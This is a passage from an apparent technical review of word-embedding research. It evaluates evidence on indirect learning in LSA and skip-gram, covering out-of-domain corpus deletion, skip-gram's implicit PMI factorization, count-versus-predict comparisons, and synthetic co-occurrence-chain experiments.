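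In the abstract they are more careful and write only that LSA "may not be efficiently exploiting" long chains and global relations. The abstract and conclusion differ in this way in both versions of the paper. In the 2017 abstract they also warned that LSA can lose a great deal if its number of dimensions stays fixed, but they left this out of the 2018 abstract. Someone who read only the later abstract would not learn that the result for LSA changes direction with the number of dimensions.

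The TOEFL scores add very little to the case. Neither method's score changed significantly, yet Altszyler and colleagues interpret the two results in opposite ways. They say LSA's result shows that it cannot use out-of-domain documents, and that skip-gram behaved as it did in the category test. They report no test of the difference between the two methods.

The test also has only 20 questions, so each answer is worth five percentage points. The formula that Landauer and Dumais fitted to their score z predicts a small effect. If a word occurs in 22 passages, and the corpus is cut from 30,000 passages to 7,500 without removing any of those 22, the predicted z falls from 1.22 to 1.00. This lowers the chance of a right answer from about 65 to 56 per cent, a difference of fewer than two questions out of 20. The prediction is rough because the formula comes from a different corpus and a different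 procedure, but a test this short could easily miss an effect of the size that Landauer and Dumais reported, so failing to find one doesn't contradict them.

The contrast between the methods therefore depends on ten categories and one measure. The silhouette score depends on the size of the cosines as well as their order. Suppose a word has an average cosine of 0.2 with its own category and 0.05 with the nearest other one. If distance is one minus the cosine, the word's score is (0.95 − 0.8) / 0.95, or 0.16. If every cosine doubles, the score rises to 0.33, although each word still has the same nearest neighbours. The TOEFL test depends only on which answer comes closest, so LSA could improve on categories without getting better at choosing synonyms. This doesn't make the category result wrong, but a 55 per cent loss in silhouette score is not the same as getting 55 per cent fewer words right.

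The ten subcorpora at each size provide only limited evidence that the result is reliable. Once all the out-of-domain documents are removed, only one corpus can remain, so all ten samples contain the same text. The small error bars show that the scores barely depend on which documents are removed first, but not whether ten other categories would give the same result. Still, the effect on LSA is hard to attribute to chance because it is orderly, with gains at the three lowest settings and losses at the three highest.

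### What the deletion leaves in place

Out-of-domain deletion can break only some of the chains between test words. Suppose *coffee* and *tea* are both test words. A document that contains both stays in the corpus. If *coffee* appears with *cup* in one document and *tea* appears with *cup* in another, those documents stay too. All first-order and second-order connections between test words therefore remain.

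Out-of-domain deletion can remove only the middle links of longer chains. For example, *coffee* might appear with *harvest*, *harvest* with *leaves*, and *leaves* with *tea*. Deletion could remove an article about autumn that links *harvest* to *leaves*. This breaks the chain only if no remaining document contains both words. Otherwise, it weakens the chain by making that link rarer.

Deleting the out-of-domain documents does not change the counts for the test words, because each of those documents has a zero in every test word's row. Removing a column of zeros changes neither the dot product of two rows nor their vector lengths. A word's entropy weight may change slightly, since in some versions it depends on the number of documents, but it multiplies the whole row by one number and so does not affect cosines. In the weighted table before compression, the cosines between test words, and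 therefore the scores on both tests, are the same with and without the out-of-domain documents.

This makes the experiment a test of compression in LSA, because any change in LSA's scores must come from what truncated SVD does with the rest of the table. The losses at 300 dimensions and above mean that documents without any test words had been improving those words' vectors, and the gains at 20 and below mean that the same documents had been making them worse.

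The experiment also tests only part of what Landauer and Dumais meant by indirect learning. They included learning about a word from any passage that doesn't contain it, whereas Altszyler and colleagues could delete only documents containing none of the roughly 100 test words. If *coffee* and *tea* are both test words, a document about tea that never mentions coffee stays in the corpus, though it is probably better indirect evidence about *coffee* than most. LSA might learn a good deal from such documents, and this experiment would not detect it.

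Altszyler and colleagues could reply that Landauer and Dumais made the broader claim that almost any paragraph helps with thousands of words it doesn't contain. For the 100 test words, documents that contain none of them are a fair sample of ordinary paragraphs. If such documents help only when LSA has more dimensions than it needs, the broader claim is doubtful, even if documents about tea do improve LSA's representation of "coffee". This is a good reply, and it leaves the experiment as evidence specifically against indirect learning from unrelated text.

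### Skip-gram may simply need more text

Deletion lowered skip-gram's category scores at almost every number of dimensions, which counts as indirect learning. Altszyler and colleagues also attribute the higher scores without deletion to higher-order co-occurrence, but the scores alone can't establish that.

Skip-gram learns in small steps, so a smaller corpus also means less training. Deletion keeps every window that trains the target vector of *coffee* but removes windows that train the context vectors of words such as *cup* and *harvest*. Those context vectors then stay closer to their starting values, and they move the vectors of *coffee* and *tea* in less informative directions.

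The fall in skip-gram's scores therefore has two possible explanations. The deleted documents may have contained information about how *harvest* relates to *leaves* that passed along the chain to *coffee* and *tea*. Or they may only have given the context vectors more training, which extra passes through the remaining documents could have provided just as well. Altszyler and colleagues had already found that LSA does better than Word2vec on small and medium-sized corpora, so they had reason to expect skip-gram's scores to fall with any loss of text.

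Altszyler and colleagues don't report two tests that could separate the explanations. The first would train skip-gram on the reduced corpus until it had made as many updates as it makes on the full one. If its score recovered, the deleted text had helped mainly by adding updates. The second would put the deleted documents back with their words shuffled among them, which would keep the amount of text and the word frequencies but destroy the real co-occurrences.

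The comparison with LSA doesn't show how much of skip-gram's loss was due to undertraining, though they could argue that it accounts for this because LSA improved when the same documents were removed. LSA isn't trained gradually, so removing documents can't leave it undertrained.

The settings may also have favoured the full corpus. Altszyler and colleagues chose skip-gram's window and number of noise words based on performance on TASA and kept them fixed as the corpus shrank, although Mikolov and colleagues had recommended different numbers of noise words for small and large corpora. The number of dimensions could vary for both methods, but it is the most important setting for LSA, whereas, according to the 2017 paper, skip-gram is not very sensitive to it. Adjusting only that setting therefore helps LSA more than skip-gram when the corpus is smaller.

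### Whether a learner could change its dimensions

The case against indirect learning in LSA depends on comparing 20 dimensions on the reduced corpus with 100 on the full one. Altszyler and colleagues reasonably argue that, to find out what LSA can learn from a corpus, one should use the number of dimensions that works best for that corpus. Deleting documents while keeping 300 dimensions also weakens the compression, because LSA then has the same number of dimensions for fewer documents. This brings it closer to the uncompressed table, which did badly on the synonym test in 1997. The loss at 300 dimensions might therefore come from weaker compression rather than missing information.

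The number of dimensions was chosen using scores on the test itself. The highest of the eight scores is likely to be somewhat too high, and averaging over ten subcorpora doesn't correct for this, because the test words are the same each time. Choosing the dimensions on five of the categories and scoring the other five would have removed the problem. The bias affects both scores being compared, so it probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

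The choice of the number of dimensions raises a larger difficulty for a theory of human learning, because a child has no set of correct answers to guide it. In *Impact of Corpus Size and Dimensionality of LSA Spaces from Wikipedia Articles*, Cai, Cheng and colleagues found that the best number for marking students' answers could be as low as 17, but noted that one may not be able to find it without human ratings. Where no ratings exist, they recommend 300 as a safe choice. Altszyler and colleagues found that deletion did make LSA perform worse at 300 dimensions, as Landauer and Dumais would predict.

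A learner might adjust its number of dimensions using some other signal, such as how well it predicts the next text it reads. The experiment doesn't show that this would lead to 20 dimensions on the reduced corpus and 100 on the full one. Adjusting the number this way would also change Landauer and Dumais's theory, in which the right number reflects the structure of what speakers mean. On that view, a child who has read little about history needs as many dimensions as one who has read a lot.

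LSA trained on the reduced corpus with 20 dimensions is also specialized. It sorts ten rare categories well, but Altszyler and colleagues do not report how it does on the other 43, and the deleted documents were those that contained none of the words in the ten. A person needs one vocabulary for all purposes, and every document contains some of its words, so no document is out-of-domain. Finding documents to delete was already a problem when the test had 530 words. Deleting documents can therefore improve LSA only when somebody has decided in advance which few words matter.

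The results at low dimensions still support Altszyler and colleagues. With the number of dimensions fixed at 5, 10 or 20, adding unrelated documents made LSA worse at the category test. They attribute this to the variety of topics in TASA, which so few dimensions can't fully represent, leaving less capacity for the test words. Holding the dimensions fixed therefore favours Landauer and Dumais if people's semantic spaces have hundreds of dimensions, but counts against them if those spaces have about 20. The 1997 synonym scores were much better near 300 dimensions than at two or three, which makes hundreds more plausible for a general vocabulary, but those scores come from LSA and not from people.

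The experiment therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's. Removing unrelated text from LSA's corpus may help an engineer who cares about a few categories and can test different settings. On the same evidence, a learner with a few hundred dimensions and no way to retune them would benefit from keeping that text.

### Specialised corpora in other studies

No one seems to have published a direct replication of the deletion experiment. But several studies have compared specialised corpora with general ones, and Altszyler and colleagues use some of them to support their account of LSA. One of these, which they date to 2006, is a paper by Benjamin Stone, Simon Dennis, Peter Kwantes and colleagues on how well models match people's ratings of document similarity. In that study, LSA did as well or better when trained on a smaller corpus chosen for the task.

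Stone's later work on the same problem gave more mixed results. *Comparing methods for single paragraph similarity analysis* (Stone, Dennis and Kwantes, 2011) compared six models with human ratings of 23 paragraphs of entertainment news and 50 paragraphs from a newswire. *The Development and Assessment of the Semantic Fields Model of Visual Salience* (Stone, 2010) describes these comparisons in detail. For each set, Stone used search queries to pick out 1,000 relevant Wikipedia articles. On the newswire paragraphs, nearly all the models did better with these articles than with a year of summaries from the *Toronto Star*. On the entertainment paragraphs, the Wikipedia articles worked no better than the corpus of entertainment news from which the paragraphs were taken.

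Stone also included a plain vector space model, which uses weighted word counts without compressing them. After he added the 50 newswire paragraphs to the Wikipedia corpus, this model's similarity estimates correlated at 0.67 with the human ratings, compared with 0.60 for LSA. Text that doesn't contain a word can hardly affect how the plain model represents that word, so if specialised corpora helped LSA mainly by removing harmful indirect influences, they should help the plain model much less.

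In another of Stone's experiments, chosen Wikipedia articles helped the plain model almost as much as they helped LSA. He recorded the eye movements of 49 people as they searched three websites, and predicted where they would look from the similarity between their goal and the text on a page. Using Wikipedia articles chosen for each website instead of TASA improved the Bayesian information criterion, a score for how well a model fits the data, by 10,653 points for LSA and 9,427 for the plain model. Most of the advantage evidently came from better direct evidence about the relevant words and did not depend on compression.

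A specialised corpus usually changes the direct evidence about a word, meaning the texts that contain it. Cai and colleagues give the example of *force*. In a space built from 4,000 Wikipedia sections about physics, its nearest neighbours were *exert*, *act*, *pull*, *experience* and *push*. In a space of the same size built from random sections, they were *belligerent*, *offensive*, *gun*, *command* and *patrol*. The physics corpus helps with *force* partly because it leaves out text that uses the word in its military sense. In their out-of-domain deletion, Altszyler and colleagues kept every document that contained a test word, whatever its sense. Gains from specialised corpora are therefore weak support for their claim that text without the word does harm.

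Altszyler and colleagues also discuss a 2002 study by Brent Olde and colleagues, who used LSA to mark students' answers to physics questions. Olde and colleagues made a series of corpora from physics texts, removing more and more of the material unrelated to the questions. They found only small differences in performance, and no benefit from removing the wrong or irrelevant material that textbooks normally contain. Altszyler and colleagues, however, did find an improvement on categories. They would explain the difference by saying that the improvement appears only if the number of dimensions is allowed to fall.

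Cai and colleagues tested LSA on a similar task over almost the whole range of dimensions. They used answers that college students had typed to AutoTutor, a program that teaches through conversation. LSA scored each answer's similarity to the ideal answer, and they compared these scores with the ratings of two experts. They built five physics corpora from Wikipedia, ranging from 2,000 to 30,000 sections, with each corpus containing all the smaller ones. They also used five random corpora of the same sizes, and TASA.

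For answers about a sentence long, the results look much like those of Altszyler and colleagues. The physics corpora did best at around 17 dimensions, where 8,000 sections gave a correlation with the ratings of 0.428. Expanding the corpus to 30,000 sections, by adding progressively less relevant material, lowered the correlation to 0.392. The random corpora and TASA had no early peak and kept improving slowly as dimensions were added. From about 300 dimensions upwards, large corpora of all kinds performed almost equally well, with correlations of around 0.40.

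For answers of a word or a short phrase, however, the same physics corpora did not peak at a low number of dimensions. The larger ones did best at around 300 dimensions, with a correlation of 0.566, and the two smallest did significantly worse. The best number of dimensions therefore depends on the task too, and a narrow range of topics isn't enough by itself to make it low. Altszyler and colleagues saw the same dependence on task on a small scale, when deletion improved LSA's performance on categories but not on synonyms.

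Not all the evidence from specialised corpora supports a contrast between the two methods. Altszyler and colleagues cite two 2017 papers, one by Cardellino and Alemany and one by Dusserre and Padró, in which Word2vec did better on a specialised corpus than on a larger general one. They rightly point out that the corpora came from different sources and so differed in more than their range of topics. But that objection applies equally to much of the evidence that LSA does better on specialised text.

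## The case that both methods compress nearly the same counts

The mathematics of skip-gram suggests that it and LSA draw mostly on the same information. Two papers suggest otherwise. Altszyler and colleagues concluded that skip-gram uses the whole corpus and LSA does not. Three years earlier, Pennington and colleagues had said nearly the reverse, that skip-gram wastes corpus-wide counts because it trains on one window at a time.

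### The charge against skip-gram

Pennington and colleagues were complaining mainly about repeated work. If *ice* appears near *water* a thousand times, skip-gram corrects its vectors a thousand times and never uses the total. Their own method, GloVe, first counts how often each pair of words appears in the same window, and then fits the vectors to the logarithms of those counts:

w · c + b_w + b_c ≈ log(count of w with c)

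The program also learns b_w and b_c, one number for each word, which can account for how common the word is. Errors on rare pairs matter less because a pair with a count below 100 gets the weight (count/100)^(3/4), while every pair with a count of 100 or more gets 1. A pair seen once gets 0.03. The paper estimates that a corpus ten times as large has only about six times as many nonzero counts, so the computation needed for fitting grows more slowly than the corpus.

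"GloVe: Global Vectors for Word Representation" also reported better scores for GloVe than for skip-gram. The main test used analogy questions such as "man is to woman as king is to what?", answered by finding the word whose vector is nearest to king − man + woman. After training on six billion words, GloVe got 71.7 per cent right and skip-gram 69.1. SVD applied to corpus-wide counts scored 7.3 per cent with raw counts and 60.1 with the logarithm of the count plus one. Skip-gram beat both without using corpus-wide totals, so access to totals was evidently not what mattered most. The paper's conclusion is milder than its introduction, and describes the two families of methods as "not dramatically different at a fundamental level".

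### What skip-gram's training adds up to

In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), Levy and Goldberg derived what skip-gram with negative sampling is trained to approximate. They summed its objective over the whole corpus and grouped the terms by word pair.

For a target word w and a context word c, let x be the dot product of their vectors. Let #(w, c) be the number of times the pair occurs, #(w) and #(c) the number of pairs that contain each word, and N the total number of pairs. Each real occurrence of the pair contributes log σ(x), so together they contribute #(w, c) log σ(x).

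The noise words supply the rest. Skip-gram draws k of them for each of the #(w) pairs in which w is the target, and each draw produces c with probability #(c)/N. On average, then, c serves as noise for w in k #(w) #(c)/N cases, and each of these contributes log σ(−x). The total for the pair is

#(w, c) log σ(x) + [k #(w) #(c)/N] log σ(−x)

Pair counts and word counts are the only features of the corpus that affect skip-gram's objective, so reordering the sentences doesn't change the objective if the counts stay the same.

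If there are enough dimensions, each dot product can take its best value regardless of the others. To find that value, set the derivative with respect to x to zero:

#(w, c) σ(−x) = [k #(w) #(c)/N] σ(x)

Since σ(x)/σ(−x) = e^x, this gives

x = log[#(w, c) N / (#(w) #(c))] − log k = PMI(w, c) − log k

(Levy and Goldberg assumed that skip-gram draws noise words in proportion to their frequency. Raising the frequencies to the power 3/4, as Word2vec does, changes only the term for c.)

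For example, suppose w occurs in 200 of 100,000 pairs and c in 500. By chance, they would occur together in 200 × 500 / 100,000 = 1 pair, but they do so in 20. The PMI is ln 20 = 3.00, and with k = 5 the best dot product is 3.00 − 1.61 = 1.39. Training presents the pair as real 20 times and as fake about 5 times, so the best estimate of the probability that it is real is 20/25 = 0.8, which matches σ(1.39).

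So skip-gram's objective depends on corpus totals even though the program never calculates them. The objection to window-by-window training is about computing time and has little bearing on what information reaches the vectors.

The formula also matters for indirect learning, where a model learns about two words from text that contains neither. Suppose we add text with another 10,000 pairs, none of which contains w or c. N rises to 110,000 and the PMI goes from 3.00 to 3.09. Every other pair whose words are both missing from the new text gets the same small increase, so if skip-gram reached this optimum, it would learn nothing specific about how w and c are related. Any indirect learning about the pair must therefore come from skip-gram not reaching the optimum.

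### Too few dimensions

Skip-gram always fails to reach the best possible value of its objective. Levy and Goldberg trained it on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533 words, which makes a table of about 36 billion cells. With 500 dimensions, skip-gram has about 190 million numbers to reproduce that table. With k = 5, the finished vectors missed the best possible value by 39 per cent at 100 dimensions and by 7 per cent at 1,000.

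When the vectors can't match every cell, skip-gram has to accept errors somewhere, and its objective makes errors on frequent pairs more expensive. Near the optimum, the cost of a small error in x is proportional to

[#(w, c) + k #(w) #(c)/N] σ(x) σ(−x)

For the pair in the example, this is 25 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 4. For a pair with the same PMI that is a hundred times as frequent, it is 400, so skip-gram penalizes an error of the same size a hundred times as much. Truncated SVD penalizes the two errors equally.

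Pairs that never occur are another difficulty, because their PMI is log 0, or minus infinity. Pennington and colleagues estimate that they make up 75 to 95 per cent of tables like these. Skip-gram handles them well because the loss for an unseen pair falls quickly once its dot product is negative. If a pair is expected to be drawn as noise five times, its loss is 3.47 at a dot product of 0 and 0.03 at −5, so lowering the dot product further gains little. SVD needs a finite number in every cell, so researchers usually give it positive PMI (PPMI), which replaces all negative values with zero.

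Closeness to the optimum does not determine how good the vectors are. Levy and Goldberg also tested PPMI shifted by log k, without compression. It came within 0.0001 per cent of the best value but correctly answered at most 47 per cent of grammatical analogies such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest", against 63 per cent for skip-gram. SVD applied to the same table was the furthest from the optimum at k = 5, about 95 per cent away from it, but did slightly better than skip-gram on two sets of word pairs that people had rated for similarity.

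In Levy and Goldberg's result, the skip-gram objective determines the dot product of a target vector with a context vector, but tests of similarity usually compare two target vectors. Levy and Goldberg said they knew of no formal proof that skip-gram makes the target vectors of similar words alike.

### What still differs

None of this makes skip-gram equivalent to LSA. The derivation is for a table of words by neighbouring words, and LSA starts from a table of words by documents. SVD of PPMI is a useful middle case, since it has skip-gram's windows and LSA's method of compression:

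| | LSA | SVD of PPMI | Skip-gram | GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | passage | window | window | window |
| Target for each cell | log count divided by entropy | PPMI | PMI − log k | log count, minus a learned number for each word |
| Cost of an error | squared | squared | logistic | squared |
| Weight of frequent pairs | same as rare ones | same as rare ones | higher | higher, up to a limit |
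| Unseen pairs | zero | zero | negative, exact value hardly matters | ignored |

*When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) puts four standard embedding algorithms into a common form where they differ only in target, loss and weights.

The targets of GloVe and skip-gram are more similar than the table suggests. If GloVe's bias terms were fixed at the logarithms of the word counts, its target would be PMI minus log N.

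The unit of context affects which connections between words a table contains before compression. In a word-by-word table, two words can have a cosine above zero without ever appearing together, because they need only share a neighbour. The uncompressed rows therefore contain second-order connections, which LSA gets only through compression. This helps to explain why uncompressed PPMI does about as well as skip-gram on similarity ratings, while Landauer and Dumais's uncompressed table did badly on the synonym test. But Levy and Goldberg's corpus was also more than 300 times as large as Landauer and Dumais's, which makes direct evidence about a word much easier to find.

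### Whether prediction beats counting

The first large comparison of the two kinds of method found that prediction had a great advantage over counting, which would be unexpected if they use such similar information. In *Don't count, predict!*, Baroni, Dinu and Kruszewski (2014) trained 36 count-based and 48 prediction-based models on the same 2.8 billion words and tested them on similarity ratings, synonyms, categories, analogies, and which nouns typically go with which verbs. To their surprise, prediction won a "thorough and resounding victory", and the count-based models matched the prediction-based ones only on the noun-verb task.

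The count-based models that Baroni and colleagues tested all used windows of two or five words on each side, and the prediction-based models they trained were continuous bag-of-words, the version of Word2vec that predicts the middle word. Their comparison therefore did not test LSA against skip-gram. They also mention that John Bullinaria and Joseph Levy had already used a count-based model to answer every question on the TOEFL synonym test correctly, after an exhaustive search for good settings.

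Settings turned out to explain most of the gap. Levy, Goldberg and Dagan, in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, noticed in 2015 that Word2vec came with several adjustments that its developers had already tuned. It removes some occurrences of common words, gives nearer neighbours more weight, and raises the frequencies of noise words to the power 3/4. None of these requires a neural network, so they applied them to count-based methods too. They trained 672 sets of vectors on Wikipedia, chose the settings on one half of each test and scored them on the other half. With a window of two words on each side, the results were:

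| | Similarity ratings (average correlation over six tests) | General analogies | Grammatical analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPMI, uncompressed | 0.61 | 68% | 54% |
| SVD of PPMI | 0.63 | 59% | 47% |
| Skip-gram | 0.63 | 69% | 64% |
| GloVe | 0.57 | 67% | 59% |

SVD and skip-gram perform equally well on similarity ratings. Choosing the best settings for each method raised scores by an average of more than 6 points over the basic versions, often more than switching methods could.

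Levy and colleagues think that Baroni and colleagues compared a tuned Word2vec with basic count-based methods. They single out how Baroni and colleagues weighted the word vectors after an SVD. The vectors can be multiplied by the singular values, by their square roots, or not at all, and Baroni and colleagues used the full singular values, which is the textbook method. In Levy and colleagues' basic setup, the textbook method gave an average correlation of 0.55 with the similarity ratings, compared with 0.61 for either alternative.

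In their tests, skip-gram also beat GloVe on everything except one set of analogies, where it trailed slightly under the weaker of two scoring rules. On a corpus of 10.5 billion words, skip-gram took about half a day to train and GloVe took several days, while the traditional count-based methods needed too much memory to run properly. In practice, then, the charge against skip-gram was weak even as a complaint about efficiency.

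Skip-gram kept a clear advantage on grammatical analogies. Levy and colleagues suggested that these analogies depend on common words such as *the* and *will*, and that skip-gram handles such words better. This could be because it gives frequent pairs more weight or because it keeps the negative associations that PPMI discards, but they could not tell which.

### The table that skip-gram compresses

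Levy and Goldberg had shown what skip-gram aims for, but not where it ends up when it has too few dimensions. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved this for a close approximation of skip-gram. They gave each word a single vector instead of two, and replaced the logistic loss with a simpler one that is accurate when dot products are small, as they are early in training. If P_wc is the proportion of pairs that are w with c, and P_w and P_c are the proportions for the single words, the loss for the pair becomes

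P_wc (x²/4 − x) + P_w P_c (x²/4 + x)

Completing the square turns this, apart from a constant, into

¼ (P_wc + P_w P_c)(x − M)², where M = (P_wc − P_w P_c) / [½ (P_wc + P_w P_c)]

The approximated skip-gram is therefore fitting its dot products to M by least squares. Like PMI, M compares how often a pair occurs with how often chance predicts, but it always lies between −2 and 2:

| Observed frequency ÷ chance frequency | PMI | M |
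|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | −2.00 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 3.00 | 1.81 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 2.00 |

Karkada and colleagues then weighted the pairs so that the factor in front of the square is the same for every pair. This leaves the problem that truncated SVD solves, and the best d-dimensional vectors come from the d leading eigenvectors of the table of M values. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per word, that multiplying by the table only rescales. The leading eigenvectors are those with the largest scaling factors, or eigenvalues.

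They checked the approximation by training on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, with 10,000 words in the vocabulary and 200 dimensions:

| | General analogies | Similarity ratings (MEN) |
|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 68.0% | 0.744 |
| Approximated skip-gram | 65.1% | 0.755 |
| Leading eigenvectors of M | 66.3% | 0.755 |
| SVD of PPMI | 50.6% | 0.740 |
| SVD of PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 |

All five rows start from the same text, and the first four score almost equally on similarity ratings. On analogies, replacing PPMI with M closes most of the gap between SVD and skip-gram, even though every cell of M has the same weight. So, at least on these questions, skip-gram's advantage seems to come more from how it treats rare and unseen pairs than from the extra weight it gives frequent ones. Nobody knows whether this also holds for the grammatical analogies on which skip-gram did best in 2015, because Karkada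 and colleagues didn't report those separately.

In their solution, the approximated skip-gram also starts from very small random vectors and learns the eigenvectors one at a time, beginning with the largest eigenvalue, so stopping early has the same effect as using fewer dimensions. Learning a direction with eigenvalue λ takes a time of about (1/λ) ln(λ/s²), where s is its starting size, so halving the eigenvalue roughly doubles the training time. In their Wikipedia vectors, the first direction picked out names such as *jones* and *frank*, the second words about government, and the third words about places.

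The solution is exact only for the approximation. One step of the argument about random starting vectors still lacks a rigorous proof, and ordinary skip-gram mixes the directions slightly as it learns them. The close match in both scores and directions is good evidence that the simplifications lose little, though Karkada and colleagues tested only modest vocabularies and not GloVe.

### Why eigenvectors depend on the whole table

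If v is an eigenvector of a table M with eigenvalue λ, its entry for word i satisfies

λ v(i) = Σ M(i, j) v(j)

where the sum runs over all words j. The entry for *microprocessor* therefore depends on the entry for *computer*, which depends on the entry for *science*, and so on through the vocabulary. One can't work out any entry from its own row alone.

The chain from *microprocessor* through *computer* and *science* to *quantum* is short enough to calculate. Make a table with 1 for each pair that appears together and 0 everywhere else, and keep only the leading eigenvector. Then add text in which *computer* and *science* appear together more often, so that their cell rises from 1 to 2. The row for *microprocessor* stays the same, but its numbers change:

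| | Middle link = 1 | Middle link = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry for *microprocessor* in the eigenvector | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Dot product, *microprocessor* and *computer* | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Dot product, *microprocessor* and *quantum* | 0.22 | 0.18 |

The added text doesn't contain *microprocessor*, but it changes how the compressed table represents the word. It strengthens the chain between *microprocessor* and *quantum* yet makes the two words less strongly associated, because the best one-dimensional approximation mainly fits the strong middle pair in the chain.

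LSA also keeps the leading eigenvectors of a word-by-word table, as the approximated skip-gram does with M. The word vectors in an SVD of LSA's weighted table X come from the eigenvectors of B = XX′, the table of dot products between words, so truncating the SVD to k dimensions keeps the k leading eigenvectors of B. Apart from LSA's use of passages and skip-gram's use of windows, the main difference is that the co-occurrence expected by chance is subtracted in M but not in B. LSA instead uses entropy weights to stop common words from dominating.

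Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, proposed a model to explain what the leading eigenvectors contain. Each word in the model has a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as feminine or royal, and each attribute independently affects which other words the word occurs with. The leading eigenvectors of the PMI table then track these attributes, so the difference between the vectors for *man* and *woman* equals the difference between those for *king* and *queen*.

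In 2020, Hsiao-Yu Chiang and colleagues found, surprisingly, that such analogies survive the removal of all text in which the paired words occur together. Korchinski and colleagues used their model to explain this. They set the cells for pairs such as *king* and *queen* to zero in a table built from Wikipedia, and accuracy hardly fell. With eight attributes, their model has 256 words and 65,536 cells, and such a deletion changes only 256 of those cells. *King* and *queen* still differ in how they occur with every other masculine or feminine word, which is enough to preserve the eigenvector.

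This is evidence that a word's vector doesn't depend much on any one of its pairings. It isn't evidence of indirect learning, since the rest of the row for *king* comes from text that contains *king*. It even suggests that indirect learning is limited. If deleting the most relevant cells hardly changes the leading eigenvectors, adding a few paragraphs about something else shouldn't change them much either. That is compatible with the tiny gains per paragraph that Landauer and Dumais estimated, but it means only a large body of text could make a visible difference.

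*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) deals with calendar words, and Nava and Wyart (2026) extended the theory to categories in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. They started from WordNet, a database that records, for example, that an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. They found that words closer together in WordNet occur together more often. They proved that if the association between words falls steadily with their distance in WordNet, the leading eigenvectors separate the broadest branches first and finer ones later. Among organisms, one of the first directions separates plants from animals, and the next ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

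Nava and Wyart confirmed this pattern in word vectors and in Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. They calculated their "word2vec" vectors directly, as the leading eigenvectors of M. The agreement therefore supports their account of what the table contains, but it applies to Word2vec itself only as far as the approximation by Karkada and colleagues holds.

If broad distinctions come first, unrelated documents can do harm when there are few dimensions, because they add broad distinctions that take up those dimensions. This fits what Altszyler and colleagues say about LSA. But the same should apply to skip-gram, so it is puzzling that deleting unrelated documents lowered skip-gram's scores even at low dimensions. One possible reason is that skip-gram was undertrained and so learned fewer directions. Another is that skip-gram uses windows as contexts, while LSA uses documents. Repeating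 the deletions with an SVD of window counts would help to separate these explanations, because it uses skip-gram's contexts but isn't trained gradually, so it can't be undertrained.

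## Tests on words that never appear together

LSA and skip-gram can both mathematically relate words that never appear together, but the mathematics doesn't determine how strongly. The strength is hard to measure in ordinary text because short chains of co-occurring words connect nearly every pair of words. Several researchers have therefore invented small languages in which they know every chain between two words. Others have removed particular links from the co-occurrence counts of real text.

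### Chains of two links and four

Schlechtweg and colleagues invented word pairs instead of sentences. They made three groups of ten target words and measured how similar the vectors became within each group. The groups differ only in what the targets share. The table gives the average cosine distance between targets, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for unrelated ones:

| What the targets share | Example chain | Links | PPMI | SVD of PPMI | Skip-gram |
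|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their neighbours | a – c – b | 2 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Only their neighbours' neighbours | a – c – u – e – b | 4 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Neither | none | none | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.79 |

Uncompressed PPMI detects the two-link chains but misses the four-link ones. SVD and skip-gram both make two targets look identical even when only four-link chains connect them. This is indirect learning in the strict sense, because the pairs that supply the middle links, c with u and u with e, contain neither a nor b.

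The longer chain makes words more similar than the shorter one, which seems odd. Schlechtweg and colleagues suspected this happened because, in the group with shared neighbours, those neighbours had nothing in common with one another. They made another set in which the targets shared both their neighbours and their neighbours' neighbours. The distances for SVD and skip-gram fell to 0.0, while the distance for PPMI stayed about the same at 0.56.

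They also suggested how skip-gram does this. Since c and e occur with the same words, training pulls their context vectors in the same direction. The context vector of c then pulls on the target vector of a, and the context vector of e pulls on the target vector of b, so these two target vectors also move in the same direction.

A small version of the data shows how SVD does it. Suppose *a* occurs once with each of *c* and *d*, *b* occurs once with each of *e* and *f*, and *c*, *d*, *e* and *f* each occur once with *u* and *v*. The table of counts then contains two patterns that involve *a* and *b*. One has a singular value of 3.16 and gives *a* and *b* equal values, while the other has a singular value of 1.41 and gives them opposite values. When both patterns are kept, they cancel, and *a* and *b* have a cosine of zero. If truncation drops the weaker pattern, the vectors for *a* and *b*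 become identical.

These data are much tidier than real text. Pairs without a target word outnumber pairs with one by about a thousand to one, and the neighbours in the four-link group never occur with unrelated words, whereas a real word's neighbours occur with thousands of them. The simulation shows that both methods can use a four-link chain, but not how much they gain from such chains in real text.

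### Adding indirect pairs to real text

Schlechtweg and colleagues then tried real text. They reasoned that if SVD and skip-gram already use indirect links, turning those links into direct ones should help only PPMI. They extracted 57 million word pairs from a million random sentences of a web corpus, about 10 million words. For each word below a frequency limit, they then added pairs linking it to its neighbours' neighbours, until it had two invented pairs for every real one. They tried three limits, which added about 22, 99 and 218 million pairs.

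They scored the vectors on WordSim353, a standard set of word pairs that people have rated for similarity. Before the additions, the correlation with people's ratings was 0.51 for SVD, 0.43 for skip-gram and 0.41 for PPMI. PPMI improved with the middle limit, as they had predicted, but SVD and skip-gram got worse every time, SVD by as much as 0.17.

Schlechtweg and colleagues had not expected this, since adding information that a method already has should do no harm. The added pairs may have drowned out the real ones, which they outnumbered by almost four to one at the highest limit. Whatever the reason, this experiment is weaker evidence than the test with invented pairs. The additions did not help SVD and skip-gram, but that does not show that the two methods already had the information, because harmful additions would not help a method that lacked it either.

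### Why this SVD is not LSA

These results don't test LSA directly. Schlechtweg and colleagues compressed a table of words by neighbouring words, whereas LSA compresses a table of words by documents. This difference changes which chains of co-occurrence count as links between words.

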